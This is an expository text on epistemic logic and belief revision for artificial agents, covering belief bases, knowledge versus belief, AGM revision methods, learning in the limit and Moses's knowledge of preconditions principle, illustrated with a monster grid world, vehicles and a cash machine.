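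The condition of equal bases is essential here. Under Lorini's 2018 definition, which lacks it, v is accessible from w whenever everything in the base at w is true at v, whatever the agent believes at v. If the base at w is {p}, the accessible states include one where p is true and the agent's base is empty. The agent does not implicitly believe p in that state, so at w it implicitly believes p without implicitly believing that it does.

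Axiom D, which excludes contradictory beliefs, is not guaranteed to hold. Suppose the agent smells something at (1,1), goes Up anyway, survives, and smells something at (1,2). If there is one monster, the smell at (1,1) means the monster is at (1,2) or (2,1), and the smell at (1,2) means it is at (1,3) or (2,2). No state in U makes both s₁₁ and s₁₂ true, so no state is accessible, and the clause for □ holds trivially for every formula. The agent therefore implicitly believes both that the monster is in the centre and that every cell, including the centre, is free. A rule that lets it enter any cell it believes to be free then lets it enter every cell.

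The two smell reports conflict only under the assumption that there is a single monster, and the agent can't tell whether its nose has failed or there are two monsters. Its explicit beliefs remain the same short list, so it at least has something to repair by belief revision.

Lorini excludes such cases by definition. In his consistent models, the actual state and every state in U must each have access to at least one state in U, which restores axiom D. Engesser and colleagues instead leave it to the modeller to avoid actions that can produce an inconsistent base, and give the example of an action that always adds both p and ¬p. Neither approach helps when a real sensor reports something the designer thought impossible.

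A vehicle with several sensors can keep conflicting reports separate. In an example from *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019), car A's lidar indicates that car B is slow, while its radar indicates that B is fast. A considers two sets of worlds possible, one that agrees with the lidar and one that agrees with the radar. It is undecided about B's speed but has consistent beliefs about everything else. If A had put both reports into a single belief base, together with the fact that a car cannot be both slow and fast, it would have believed every statement.

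### Comparison with other models of false belief

A designer can also represent false beliefs by writing down a Kripke model directly, as in the earlier version of the broken nose example. Lorini objects to such models, but his belief-base semantics yields the same logic as certain Kripke-style models whose worlds carry lists of explicit beliefs. He proves that a formula of his language is satisfiable in one semantics exactly when it is satisfiable in the other. A belief base gives the designer a shorter description that is connected to something the agent stores. On the 7 by 7 grid with two monsters, a few smell reports and three rules replace a list of every monster placement that is still possible.

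*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) allows an agent's beliefs to be wrong in more ways. A possible world, or "alternative reality", is a whole transition system with a believed past, a set of believed current states and possible futures, whereas in a Kripke model it is a single node. A vehicle can therefore be mistaken about how long the road is or how other cars move, as well as about the present state. A belief is a set of alternative realities. These may differ from the ground truth in any way, and the set need not include it. A "belief formation function" determines which belief the vehicle holds after each history of observations, given the general statements it currently trusts.

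In Rakow's running example, a car called *ego* wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. Turning is safe if the other car is fast, because it will have passed, but leads to a collision if it is slow. *Ego* believes, correctly, that red cars are fast and blue cars slow, but its colour sensor swaps red and blue for cars at least two tiles away. So at first it believes that a slow blue car is a fast red one and that it should turn. One step later, when it has to decide, the cars are close enough for the sensor to work. *Ego* corrects its belief and drives straight on, so its false belief has done no harm.

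Rakow then considers a sensor that always swaps the colours. A designer who knows of the fault can still program *ego* to turn exactly when it believes that turning would cause a crash, and the car will never crash. Rakow does not count this car as deciding for itself, because its actions contradict its beliefs. This verdict is reasonable. Testing only outcomes would not reveal that all of *ego*'s beliefs about car types are false.

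Belief bases can express such errors less freely. Each state assigns truth values to atoms chosen by the designer, and does not include the rules by which actions change the state. The agent can be wrong about where a monster is or how many monsters there are, but it would need atoms that describe monsters at different times to be wrong about whether they move.

### Logical omniscience

Implicit belief makes the agent logically omniscient, just as knowledge in S5 does. The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the proof, and if it believes a formula, it also believes every equivalent formula.

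Belief bases address omniscience by separating explicit from implicit belief. Since △α is an atom, it implies nothing about any other explicit belief. An agent can explicitly believe p and p → q but not q, or even p ∧ q but not p. Explicit belief therefore avoids omniscience, but it involves no reasoning. At the start of a smell-free episode, the base contains ¬s₁₁ but not ¬m₁₂, so an agent that goes Up only if △¬m₁₂ would never go Up. To get the agent to move, the designer has to use implicit belief (□), which is still omniscient.

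In Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, an agent's implicit beliefs are closed under logical consequence, and it explicitly believes only those it is aware of. A designer can describe any failure to draw a conclusion by leaving that conclusion out of the awareness set. But the logic allows any set of formulas to be the awareness set, so it does not predict which conclusions a given agent will miss. A belief base instead starts with explicit beliefs and derives the implicit ones from them. Lorini nevertheless translates his logic of belief bases efficiently into awareness logic, and uses the translation to prove that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

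A third approach is to limit how far the agent reasons. Suppose the agent finds no smell at (1,1) or (2,1) but a smell at (1,2), and that in each round it applies all its rules to everything derived so far. In the first round it derives m₁₃ ∨ m₂₂ from the smell at (1,2) and ¬m₂₂ from the lack of one at (2,1). In the second it combines these into m₁₃, and in the third it uses the rule that there is only one monster to conclude ¬m₃₂. An agent that stops after two rounds has no belief about whether the monster is at (3,2). This approach is closer to how programs work, but what the agent believes depends on how the designer has written the rules. Adding a redundant rule that derives ¬m₃₂ directly from the smell reports changes what the agent believes after one round, even though the rule adds no information.

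Bounded reasoning is also safe only for some instructions. An agent that may enter a cell only when it believes the cell to be free becomes more cautious if it misses a conclusion. But if it may enter any cell that it does not believe to be dangerous, a missed conclusion can kill it. For example, after one round the agent at (1,2) has not yet derived m₁₃, so the second instruction would allow it to go Up into the monster.

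For a small system, the designer may accept omniscience and the computing time it requires. Engesser and colleagues show that if no □ occurs inside another □, a program can evaluate a formula with a polynomial number of calls to a standard solver for propositional logic. This is feasible on their grid, but the worst case remains hard, and the problem is again PSPACE-complete when several agents have nested beliefs. Omniscience is a bigger problem in a model of a person, or of a trained network that has no solver attached.

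### When a belief amounts to knowledge

A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose the monster is at (2,3) and the agent's nose is broken. At (1,1) the agent smells nothing and concludes that (1,2) is free, which is true. If it has good reason to trust its nose, the belief is also justified. But it would have believed the same with the monster at (1,2), so it was right only by luck. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples of this general kind in 1963, in a paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

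Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, examine what epistemic logic can contribute to this question. They assume that belief obeys KD45, that the agent believes whatever it knows (Kφ → Bφ), and that it knows what it believes (Bφ → KBφ). They then distinguish three things that "defining knowledge" could mean:

- Knowledge is explicitly defined if the logic contains a theorem Kp ↔ δ, where δ does not mention K.
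- Knowledge is implicitly defined if the facts about belief leave only one possible interpretation of K.
- Knowledge is reducible to belief if adding some definition Kp ↔ δ to the logic of belief yields all the axioms for knowledge, without giving belief any new properties.

Explicit definability is equivalent to the other two together. The results depend on the axioms for knowledge. S4.4 weakens negative introspection to p → (¬Kp → K¬Kp), so an agent that doesn't know p is required to know that it doesn't only when p is true.

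| Logic of knowledge | Reducible to belief | Implicitly defined | Explicitly defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | no | yes | no |
| S4.4 | yes, as true belief | no | no |

Halpern and colleagues use a three-world model in their proof that no formula about belief can define S5 knowledge. The following story is added here to illustrate the model. Let p mean that (1,2) is free. The agent's nose cannot fail in world 1 but can fail in worlds 2 and 3.

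| World | p | Considered possible | Same information | Bp | Kp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | 2 | 2, 3 | true | false |
| 3 | false | 2 | 2, 3 | true | false |

In worlds 1 and 2 the cell is free (p), the agent believes the cell is free, believes that it believes this, and so on. Every formula built from p and the belief operator B therefore has the same truth value in both worlds. But the agent knows p only in world 1. It doesn't know p in world 2 because it has the same information there as in world 3, where p is false, even though it doesn't consider world 3 possible.

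Belief still determines S5 knowledge implicitly, because the only possible relation for K connects two worlds exactly when some world is accessible from both by belief. K must connect all such pairs because its relation contains the belief relation and is symmetric and transitive. Conversely, if K connects two worlds, the agent has the same beliefs in both, so the same worlds are accessible from each by belief, and by seriality there is at least one. For consistent belief bases, K therefore connects two states exactly when the agent has the same base in both, which is the runs-and-systems definition of knowledge with the belief base as the local state.

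In S4.4, knowledge can be defined as true belief. Halpern and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that S4.4 or any weaker logic captures knowledge, since these logics cannot distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. The definition also explains why negative introspection fails. If the agent falsely believes p, it does not know p, but it believes that it knows p, so it cannot know that it does not. Adding negative introspection (axiom 5) to this definition would make every belief true and remove the distinction between belief and knowledge. S5 knowledge cannot be reduced to belief and justification either, unless some axiom connects the two.

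Robert Stalnaker, in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), takes belief to be subjective certainty. An agent that is certain of φ is also certain that it knows φ, which gives the axiom Bφ → BKφ. If an agent that wrongly believes φ also knew that it does not know φ, its beliefs would be inconsistent, so Stalnaker gives up axiom 5 for knowledge and keeps T and 4. In his logic the agent believes φ exactly when it does not know that it does not know φ, that is, Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ. In world 3 of the three-world model, by contrast, the agent believes that (1,2) is free and also believes that it does not know this. That suits an agent that acts on a working hypothesis, but Stalnaker's axiom better describes an agent that trusts its nose completely.

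Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, construct a topological semantics in which all of Stalnaker's axioms hold. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) objects that the axioms seem plausible only because "knowledge" shifts meaning between evidence the agent already has and evidence it could obtain. For instance, an agent at (1,1) lacks the evidence that (1,2) offers about the centre but could get it by taking a step. The paper therefore uses separate operators for what is known and what is knowable, and defines belief in terms of both. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) study two versions of Stalnaker's system that are equivalent as long as knowing implies knowing that one knows (positive introspection). Without that principle, one version leaves the logic of belief unchanged, while in the other belief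 no longer obeys the standard modal axioms.

### What an engineer can check from inside the agent

A program running inside the agent can access the belief base and the background assumptions, but not the hidden state. It can check whether △α holds by looking in the base, and whether □α holds by deduction. Subjective formulas are those built only from such parts, and Engesser and colleagues prove that their truth values are the same in any two states with the same base. The program can also test whether the base is consistent with the background assumptions. An inconsistency, as with the smells at (1,1) and (1,2), shows that at least one belief or assumption is false. The program cannot detect a false belief that is consistent with everything else it believes.

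An agent cannot verify that its beliefs are true without access to the hidden state, or that it has S5 knowledge without the full set of possible runs, and it has neither. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, concedes in a footnote that what she calls a vehicle's knowledge should be called "hard beliefs", because the vehicle has no access to the ground truth. She therefore reads Kφ as "*ego* believes that it knows φ", which can be true when φ is false.

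The designer, who is outside the agent, can establish more. If the actual state satisfies the background assumptions and every formula in the base is true, then the actual state is accessible from itself, so all implicit beliefs are true. If the designer can show that both conditions hold in every state that can occur, then whatever the agent implicitly believes is true in every possible state with that base, and the agent knows it by the runs-and-systems definition. Whether beliefs amount to knowledge therefore depends on two engineering questions, whether the sensors ever write a falsehood into the base and whether the background assumptions hold wherever the agent will operate.

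The agent may also know more than it implicitly believes. For example, the memoryless agent that never leaves a smelly start knows that (2,1) is free when it is at (1,2) and smells nothing. This does not follow from its current observation and the rules of the grid, so the agent would not implicitly believe it if its belief base held only that observation. A designer could add the missing fact to the background assumptions, but it may be false in an episode that does not begin at (1,1).

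## How beliefs change when new observations arrive

An agent in the grid can learn over many episodes, by using rewards to improve its policy, or within a single episode, by finding out facts such as where the monster is. Theories of belief change deal with the second kind of learning and describe how the worlds an agent considers possible should change when an observation arrives.

### Ruling out worlds

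An agent that can trust an observation may discard every world in which the observation is false. Logicians model this as a public announcement, "public" because in a group every agent would receive the information and know that the others had too. Announcing φ turns a model M = (W, R, V) into the model M|φ, which keeps only the worlds w in W with M, w ⊨ φ and leaves R and V unchanged on those worlds. The formula [φ!]ψ, read "after the announcement of φ, ψ holds", is true at w if φ is false at w or ψ is true at w in M|φ.

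Suppose the monster is in the centre and the agent visits (2,1) before (1,2).

| Agent's move | Observation | Worlds left | Cells newly known to be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | all seven | none |
| arrives at (1,1) | no smell | w₁₃, w₂₂, w₂₃, w₃₁, w₃₂ | (1,2), (2,1) |
| Right to (2,1) | smell | w₂₂, w₃₁ | (1,3), (2,3), (3,2) |
| Left, then Up to (1,2) | smell | w₂₂ | (3,1) |

After noticing the smell at (2,1), the agent already has a safe route to the goal through (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3). At (1,2), it finds out that the monster is in the centre.

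The agent can also work out in advance what it would learn from an observation. If ψ is a statement about the environment, the agent will know ψ after learning φ exactly when it already knows φ → ψ. When only w₂₂ and w₃₁ remain possible, the agent knows that if (1,2) smells, the monster is in the centre. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) uses a version of this equivalence to reduce questions about knowledge after sensing to questions about knowledge before it.

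A true statement about the agent's own knowledge can become false when the agent learns it. Suppose only w₂₂ and w₃₁ remain possible, and someone truthfully tells the agent, "The monster is in the centre and you don't know it." This rules out w₃₁, so the agent knows where the monster is, and the statement is now false. In the convergence theorems below, only facts about the environment count as observations, so this complication does not arise.

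### Observations that are private or change the world

An announcement changes only what agents know, whereas a step Right also changes the agent's position. Dynamic epistemic logic describes both kinds of change with event models. *Learning Actions Models* (Bolander and Gierasimczuk, 2015) defines an event model as a tuple (E, Q, pre, post). E is a finite set of events, which are the different ways the action can turn out, and Q relates events that the agent cannot tell apart. The precondition pre(e) is the condition under which event e can happen, and the postcondition post(e) is what e makes true.

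If worlds also record the agent's position, the move Right from (1,1) has three events:

| Event | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| step and smell | pos₁₁ ∧ ¬m₂₁ ∧ (m₂₂ ∨ m₃₁) | pos₂₁ ∧ ¬pos₁₁ |
| step and no smell | pos₁₁ ∧ ¬m₂₁ ∧ ¬(m₂₂ ∨ m₃₁) | pos₂₁ ∧ ¬pos₁₁ |
| death | pos₁₁ ∧ m₂₁ | dead |

A product update builds the new model, whose worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which w satisfies pre(e). The agent cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) if and only if it could not tell w from v and cannot tell e from f. Atoms keep their old values unless post(e) changes them.

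If the agent smelled nothing at the start, w₂₂ and w₃₁ pair with "step and smell", and w₁₃, w₂₃ and w₃₂ pair with "step and no smell". No world pairs with "death", because the agent already knows that (2,1) is free. All five worlds remain possible, but the agent can now tell the two with a smell from the three without. An agent without a nose would have the same three events, but Q would relate the two step events, so it still could not tell any of the five worlds apart.

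Event models can also describe private observations if each agent has its own relation Q. In an example from Mocanu and colleagues, agent B reads a card, and everyone else learns that B has read it but not what is written on it. Similarly, suppose one robot in the grid waits at (1,1) and watches a second robot step to (2,1). The second robot then knows whether (2,1) smells. The first still cannot tell the five worlds apart, but it knows that the second robot knows. If the first robot had not noticed the second one leave, it would falsely believe that nothing had happened. To model this, its relation Q must lead from the actual event to a different one, just as accessibility for false belief leads away from the actual world.

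### When evidence contradicts belief

Elimination cannot undo a mistake. Suppose the monster is at (3,1), and the agent correctly smells nothing at (1,1) but misses the smell at (2,1). It discards w₂₂ and the actual world, w₃₁. It now believes (3,1) is free and may step into it. If it instead leaves, returns to (2,1) and notices the smell, it discards the three remaining worlds too. With no worlds left, the agent counts as believing every statement.

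True evidence can cause the same failure if the agent has beliefs that go beyond its evidence. An agent might believe that the monster is in the centre because it usually is. If the agent's model contains only w₂₂, a correct report of no smell at (1,2) rules out that world and leaves the model empty. To recover, the agent must have kept some record of what it would believe if the monster turned out not to be in the centre.

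Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions for such a change of mind in 1985, and the approach is known by their initials, AGM. Let Γ be the set of statements the agent believes, Γ + p everything that follows from Γ together with p, and Γ ∗ p its beliefs after revising by p. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, list the eight postulates as follows:

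| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Closure | Γ ∗ p contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p is in Γ ∗ p |
| Inclusion | Γ ∗ p ⊆ Γ + p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p is not in Γ, then Γ ∗ p = Γ + p |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is Γ ∗ p |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, revising by either gives the same beliefs |
| Superexpansion | Γ ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (Γ ∗ p) + q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q is not in Γ ∗ p, then (Γ ∗ p) + q ⊆ Γ ∗ (p ∧ q) |

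If p does not contradict the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it, as it would under elimination. If p contradicts them, the agent must accept p and give up enough of its other beliefs to stay consistent. The requirement to accept p, called success, is the most questionable postulate for a robot, because an agent whose nose sometimes fails has no general reason to trust its latest reading over its earlier ones.

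A plausibility order determines which beliefs to give up, something the AGM postulates leave open. It is a transitive relation ≤ on worlds, where w ≤ v means that w is at least as plausible as v. It compares every pair of worlds, though two worlds may tie. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. After learning p, it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where p is true. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016) note in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* that beliefs formed this way satisfy all the AGM postulates. If an agent that ranks w₂₂ first smells nothing at (1,2), it moves to the most plausible world where (1,2) does not smell.

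### Three ways to revise the order

The next observation may contradict the new beliefs too, so the agent needs a new order as well as new beliefs. Three methods of revising the order by p are common:

- Conditioning deletes the worlds where p is false and keeps the order of the rest.
- Lexicographic revision deletes nothing. It puts all worlds where p is true ahead of all worlds where p is false, and keeps the old order within each group.
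- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the worlds where p is true to the front and leaves everything else in place.

Suppose a reliable source has told the agent that the monster is on the diagonal from (1,3) to (3,1), so only w₁₃, w₂₂ and w₃₁ remain. The agent never detects a smell that isn't there, but it may miss a real one many times before noticing it, so it learns nothing from failing to detect a smell. The two useful observations are a smell at (2,1), which occurs in w₃₁ and w₂₂, and a smell at (1,2), which occurs in w₁₃ and w₂₂. The monster is actually in the centre, which the agent considers least plausible. Each cell in the table lists the worlds from most to least plausible.

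| | Conditioning | Lexicographic | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | w₃₁, w₁₃, w₂₂ | w₃₁, w₁₃, w₂₂ | w₃₁, w₁₃, w₂₂ |
| After a smell at (2,1) | w₃₁, w₂₂ | w₃₁, w₂₂, w₁₃ | w₃₁, w₁₃, w₂₂ |
| After a smell at (1,2) | w₂₂ | w₂₂, w₁₃, w₃₁ | w₁₃, w₃₁, w₂₂ |
| After another smell at (2,1) | w₂₂ | w₂₂, w₃₁, w₁₃ | w₃₁, w₁₃, w₂₂ |

After one smell, all three agents believe the monster is at (3,1). After the second, the agent using minimal revision believes the monster is at (1,3) and no longer believes that (2,1) smells, although it noticed the smell there two moves earlier. If it acts on its belief that the centre is free, it steps Right from (1,2) and dies. If it keeps going back and forth between (2,1) and (1,2), its belief about the monster's position alternates between (3,1) and (1,3) forever.

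The mistake happens at the first smell. The agent's most plausible world, w₃₁, already predicts a smell at (2,1), so minimal revision leaves the plausibility order unchanged, even though the smell is also evidence for w₂₂ over w₁₃. Lexicographic revision moves w₂₂ ahead of w₁₃.

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for sequences of observations, and Thielscher and Son also list a stronger one called independence. If the agent would not reject p on learning q alone, it should believe p after learning p and then q. Minimal revision violates this if w₃₁ ranks first and the other two worlds tie. On learning only that (1,2) smells, the agent is undecided between w₁₃ and w₂₂, so it does not reject a smell at (2,1). But if it notices the smell at (2,1) and then the one at (1,2), it is still undecided between the same two worlds, so it does not believe that (2,1) smells.

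### Whether the agent reaches the truth

The postulates require beliefs to be coherent, but coherent beliefs can stay false forever. Formal learning theory provides a test of whether they eventually become true. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) applies this test to the three methods. It assumes that the set of worlds and the set of observables are each finite or countably infinite, and that no two worlds make exactly the same observables true. The agent receives an infinite stream of observables, one at a time. The stream is sound for a world if every observable in it is true there, and complete if every observable that is true there appears at some point.

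A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it conjectures that world alone from some finite stage onward. A set of worlds is learnable if some method identifies every world in it. The agent need not be able to tell when it has reached the truth. A revision method is universal if, for every learnable set of worlds, some initial plausibility order lets it identify every world in the set.

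Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal and that minimal revision is not. Their counterexample has the same structure as the three worlds on the diagonal. If the monster is at (3,1), the agent will only ever smell something at (2,1), where it could also smell a monster in the centre. To identify w₃₁, it must therefore rank w₃₁ strictly above w₂₂ from the start, and likewise w₁₃ above w₂₂. Under minimal revision, each smell then has a more plausible explanation than w₂₂, so the agent never settles on the centre. Conditioning succeeds with the same ranking because it retains the effect of both smells.

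Universality requires a suitable initial order. If the agent using conditioning ranks w₂₂ first and the monster is at (3,1), it will believe forever that the monster is in the centre, because no observation can contradict this. The order must favour worlds with fewer smells.

If there are infinitely many worlds, a suitable order can also lack a most plausible world. Suppose an agent has to find out how many monsters there are and receives only true upper bounds, such as "at most 5". It succeeds if it always conjectures the highest number its data allow. An agent that starts with a favourite number, say 2, and keeps it as long as the data agree will never find out that there are 5, because every true upper bound for 5 also holds for 2. To learn by conditioning, the agent has to treat each number as less plausible than the next, so no number is the most plausible. Before any data arrive, it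 then believes of each number that the true one is larger, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Baltag and colleagues accept such occasional inconsistency for the sake of universality. The problem does not arise with finitely many worlds, as in the grid.

Minimal revision does better if the agent can also observe that something is absent. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* that it then identifies every world in any finite set, provided the data are true and the initial order is suitable. An order in which all worlds tie always works. In the grid, an agent that starts with all worlds tied and has a reliable nose keeps exactly the worlds that fit all its observations at the front, so its beliefs are the same as under elimination. Baltag and colleagues state that minimal revision is not universal even when the negation of every observable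 is itself observable. But the four-world example they print omits these negations, and the result of Baccini and colleagues implies that any counterexample must have infinitely many worlds.

False observations change the ranking of the methods. Baltag and colleagues call a stream fair if it is complete, contains only finitely many errors, and later corrects each error by presenting the opposite observation. On fair streams, lexicographic revision still identifies every world whenever negations are observable, but conditioning and minimal revision can fail. For example, suppose the monster is in the centre and the agent first receives a false report of no smell at (2,1), then a smell at (1,2), and finally a smell at (2,1), which corrects the error. Starting from the order in the table above, conditioning deletes all the worlds. Lexicographic revision ends with the order w₂₂, w₃₁, w₁₃, the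 same as it would without the false report. Baltag and colleagues prove that, in general, a correction cancels the error's effect on the order.

Minimal revision can fail here even if all three worlds start out tied. The false report ranks w₁₃ first, and the smell at (1,2) changes nothing because it is true in w₁₃. The correction then puts w₃₁ and w₂₂ in a tie for first. If every later observation is a smell at (2,1), the agent never decides between them, although it has already received enough evidence to do so.

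A nose that gives a wrong reading once in a thousand steps will almost certainly make infinitely many errors over an infinite run, so its stream of readings is not fair. An agent using lexicographic revision would believe each error until the next correction. An agent with such a nose needs probabilities to weigh its readings against each other.

The requirement of a complete stream is also hard to meet when an agent's actions decide what it observes. After a smell at (1,1), for instance, the agent can learn more only by entering one of the two cells that may hold the monster. If it refuses to take this risk, it never receives a complete stream, so the theorems do not apply to it.

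Convergence also does not guarantee that an agent survives until its beliefs are correct. The order that lets conditioning identify all three worlds on the diagonal makes the agent believe, after a smell at (2,1), that the monster is at (3,1) and the centre is free. If it goes Up because of this belief, it may die before the second smell can correct the belief. It should instead check that a move is safe in every world it has not ruled out, including w₂₂. This check does not help an agent that uses lexicographic revision. Such an agent never rules out any world, which lets it recover from errors but also prevents it from ever knowing that a cell is free.

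### Revising the beliefs of several agents

When several agents act together, a planner usually represents all their beliefs, including those about each other, in one Kripke model. Thielscher and Son point out that event models clearly describe how agents gain knowledge in such a model, but that there is no established way to revise it when a belief turns out to be false. They adapt the AGM postulates to these models for the case where a single agent a comes to believe a statement p about the environment.

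A Kripke model with a designated actual world makes every formula either true or false there, so the set of true formulas is always consistent, even if an agent in the model believes a contradiction. The consistency postulate therefore has to apply to each agent's beliefs separately. For the same reason, one model's set of true formulas can never be a proper subset of another's, so the inclusion postulate would be useless if it compared these sets. Thielscher and Son instead compare models only by what each agent believes about the environment.

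Adding a belief is complicated even when it contradicts nothing the agent already believes. If robot a privately learns p, removing the worlds where p is false would also change what robot b believes. Thielscher and Son copy the whole model and, in the copy, delete robot a's links to worlds where p is false. They then add a new actual world, from which robot a's links lead into the copy and robot b's links lead into the original. Robot b's beliefs, including those about robot a, do not change. But if p is false in every world that robot a considered possible, robot a has no links left and believes every statement, so this construction cannot replace revision.

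Thielscher and Son show that a generalised version of full-meet revision satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates, and all but one of the adapted postulates for sequences. When a new statement contradicts an agent's beliefs, classical full-meet revision keeps only that statement and its consequences. An agent that believed the monster was in the centre and then found the centre free would also forget that (1,2) was free. The AGM postulates allow this, so satisfying them is only weak evidence that a method is good. Thielscher and Son also develop a more refined operator based on event models, and discuss why it is hard for any operator on a single Kripke model to satisfy all the postulates for sequences.

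### Learning the background assumptions

All these methods assume that the agent already has the right set of possible worlds and knows what its actions do. Bolander and Gierasimczuk instead consider an agent that learns what its actions do. It observes pairs (s, s′), where s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it, and has to find the event model that produces them. The stream of pairs must be sound and complete, so every transition the action allows must appear at some point.

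If the agent knows that an action is deterministic and fully observes the states before and after it, the agent can identify the right model with certainty after finitely many observations. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ states, and the action has only one outcome in each. For example, opening a door works only if the door is closed and unlocked, and otherwise does nothing. The atoms "open" and "locked" give four states, so four observations, one per state, are enough to learn how the action works.

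The agent cannot reach such certainty about a non-deterministic action, because however often a coin has landed heads, the next toss could be the first to land tails. It can still identify the action in the limit, for instance by always conjecturing that the action has only the outcomes seen so far. If the agent cannot observe the action's effect, as with a switch that controls a hidden light, it generally cannot learn the action even in the limit.

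In the grid, an agent can learn how moves change its position by trying each move in each cell. Learning that the monster is fatal is harder, because a complete stream includes steps into the monster's cell, and the agent does not see where the monster is. It would have to learn this from a record of other agents' episodes that includes the monster's position.

Mocanu and colleagues propose a method that lets an agent use general facts that hold most of the time, without stating them as explicit rules. The method uses a semantics based on "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the learner must, with high probability, reach a conclusion that is rarely wrong. The agent keeps its background knowledge and a sample of partial observations. When it receives a query, it checks whether the query follows from each observation combined with the background knowledge, and accepts the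 query if this is true for enough of the observations. They call this implicit learning. They avoid constructing explicit rules because, for some simple kinds of rule, an efficient way to construct them would also solve a learning problem believed to be intractable. The queries may concern what other agents know. Under certain assumptions, the method runs in polynomial time.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a lower limit on how reliable such a conclusion is. Suppose an agent has records of 922 independent episodes, and in 97% of them it follows from the record that (3,1) was free. The agent can then be 99% confident that (3,1) is free in at least 92% of episodes of the same kind. The monster could still be there in up to 8% of them, which is too often for an agent that dies if it is wrong. The method also assumes that observations never conflict with what the agent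 already knows, so it does not help an agent whose sense of smell has misled it.

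## Why acting correctly requires knowing

Moses proves that leaving knowledge out of an agent's instructions makes no difference. The instruction "go Up only if the cell above is free" mentions only the hidden state, but an agent that obeys it in every possible run also obeys "go Up only if you know that the cell above is free", even if its designer has never thought about knowledge.

### The theorem and its proof

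Moses calls the result the knowledge of preconditions principle. It needs two definitions, both relative to a system S, the set of runs that could happen:

- A statement φ is a necessary condition for an action α if φ is true at every point of S at which the agent performs α.
- An action α is conscious if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. At two points with the same local state, the agent performs α at both or at neither.

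If an agent follows a deterministic policy and can move at every time step, all its actions are "conscious" in the sense used here, which has nothing to do with awareness.

The theorem is that if φ is a necessary condition for a conscious action α, then so is Kφ.

For the proof, suppose the agent performs α at some point without knowing φ. By the definition of K, there is a point where the agent has the same local state and φ is false. Since α is conscious, the agent performs α there too, so φ is not a necessary condition for α.

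In the 3 by 3 grid, suppose a policy goes Up after a smell at (1,1). The move does no harm if the monster is at (2,1). But the agent has the same local state when the monster is at (1,2), so the policy sends it Up in that case too. The policy therefore violates "go Up only if the cell above is free", although many of its episodes contain no violation.

Moses illustrates the theorem with a cash machine. A bank requires the machine to pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine cannot reach the bank's computers today, so it turns her away. Paying her would have complied with the rule, but a machine that pays when it is offline will, in some other run, pay a customer who doesn't have enough money. Although the rule concerns only the customer's account, to obey it in every run the machine must pay only when it knows the customer has enough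 money.

The proof makes no assumptions about timing, communication or the agent's complexity, so it gives designers a general way to show that a design is wrong, by finding a local state in which the agent acts although the condition might be false. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid recommend this method in *Fire!* (2021), and add that designers can obtain optimal protocols by letting agents act as soon as they have the necessary knowledge.

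Armando Castañeda, Yannai Gonczarowski and Moses did this for the consensus problem, in which agents must agree on a value, 0 or 1, even though some may fail. Roughly, they first derived the rule that an agent decides on 0 when it knows that some agent started with 0. Taking this rule as given, they applied the theorem again and let an agent decide on 1 when it knows that nobody knows of a 0. No other protocol is always at least as fast as theirs and sometimes faster.

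### What the theorem leaves open

Knowing is necessary for acting correctly, but not sufficient. An agent that knows that (1,2) is free may still never act. It may also know that one condition holds but violate another. For example, a cash machine may check that the balance covers a withdrawal and then pay it out twice.

If the only requirement is that φ be true when the agent acts, the agent can safely act whenever it knows φ, because what it knows is true. But a specification normally also includes a goal, and the agent may be unable to get the knowledge it needs to reach that goal. By the theorem, an agent that notices a smell at (1,1) cannot leave the start without breaking the rule that it may enter only free cells. In the other five placements of the monster, it can always find a safe route by exploring cells it knows to be free. The best policy that obeys the rule therefore reaches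 the goal with probability 5/7. A policy that gambles after a smell reaches the goal with probability 6/7 and dies with probability 1/7.

The theorem also does not explain how the agent finds out that it knows something. Moses points out that a ten-line program can satisfy it without exploring any alternative scenarios. The program needs only a test of its own local state that fails in every state where the condition might be false. In the register with one bit for each possible monster cell, the program checks whether a certain bit is 0. Moses therefore divides the designer's work into getting the necessary information to the agent and enabling the agent to detect that it has it. A trained policy that obeys the rule in every run must also distinguish the safe local states from the others, but the theorem does not identify which part of the network does so.

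### Policies that use chance

Many learners choose some of their actions at random. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. Such actions are not conscious, because the agent may go Up at one point and stay put at another where it has the same local state. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) states the theorem only for deterministic protocols in synchronous systems. Moses notes that variants exist for nondeterministic protocols, and for asynchronous systems, in which an agent's local state does not determine when it moves.

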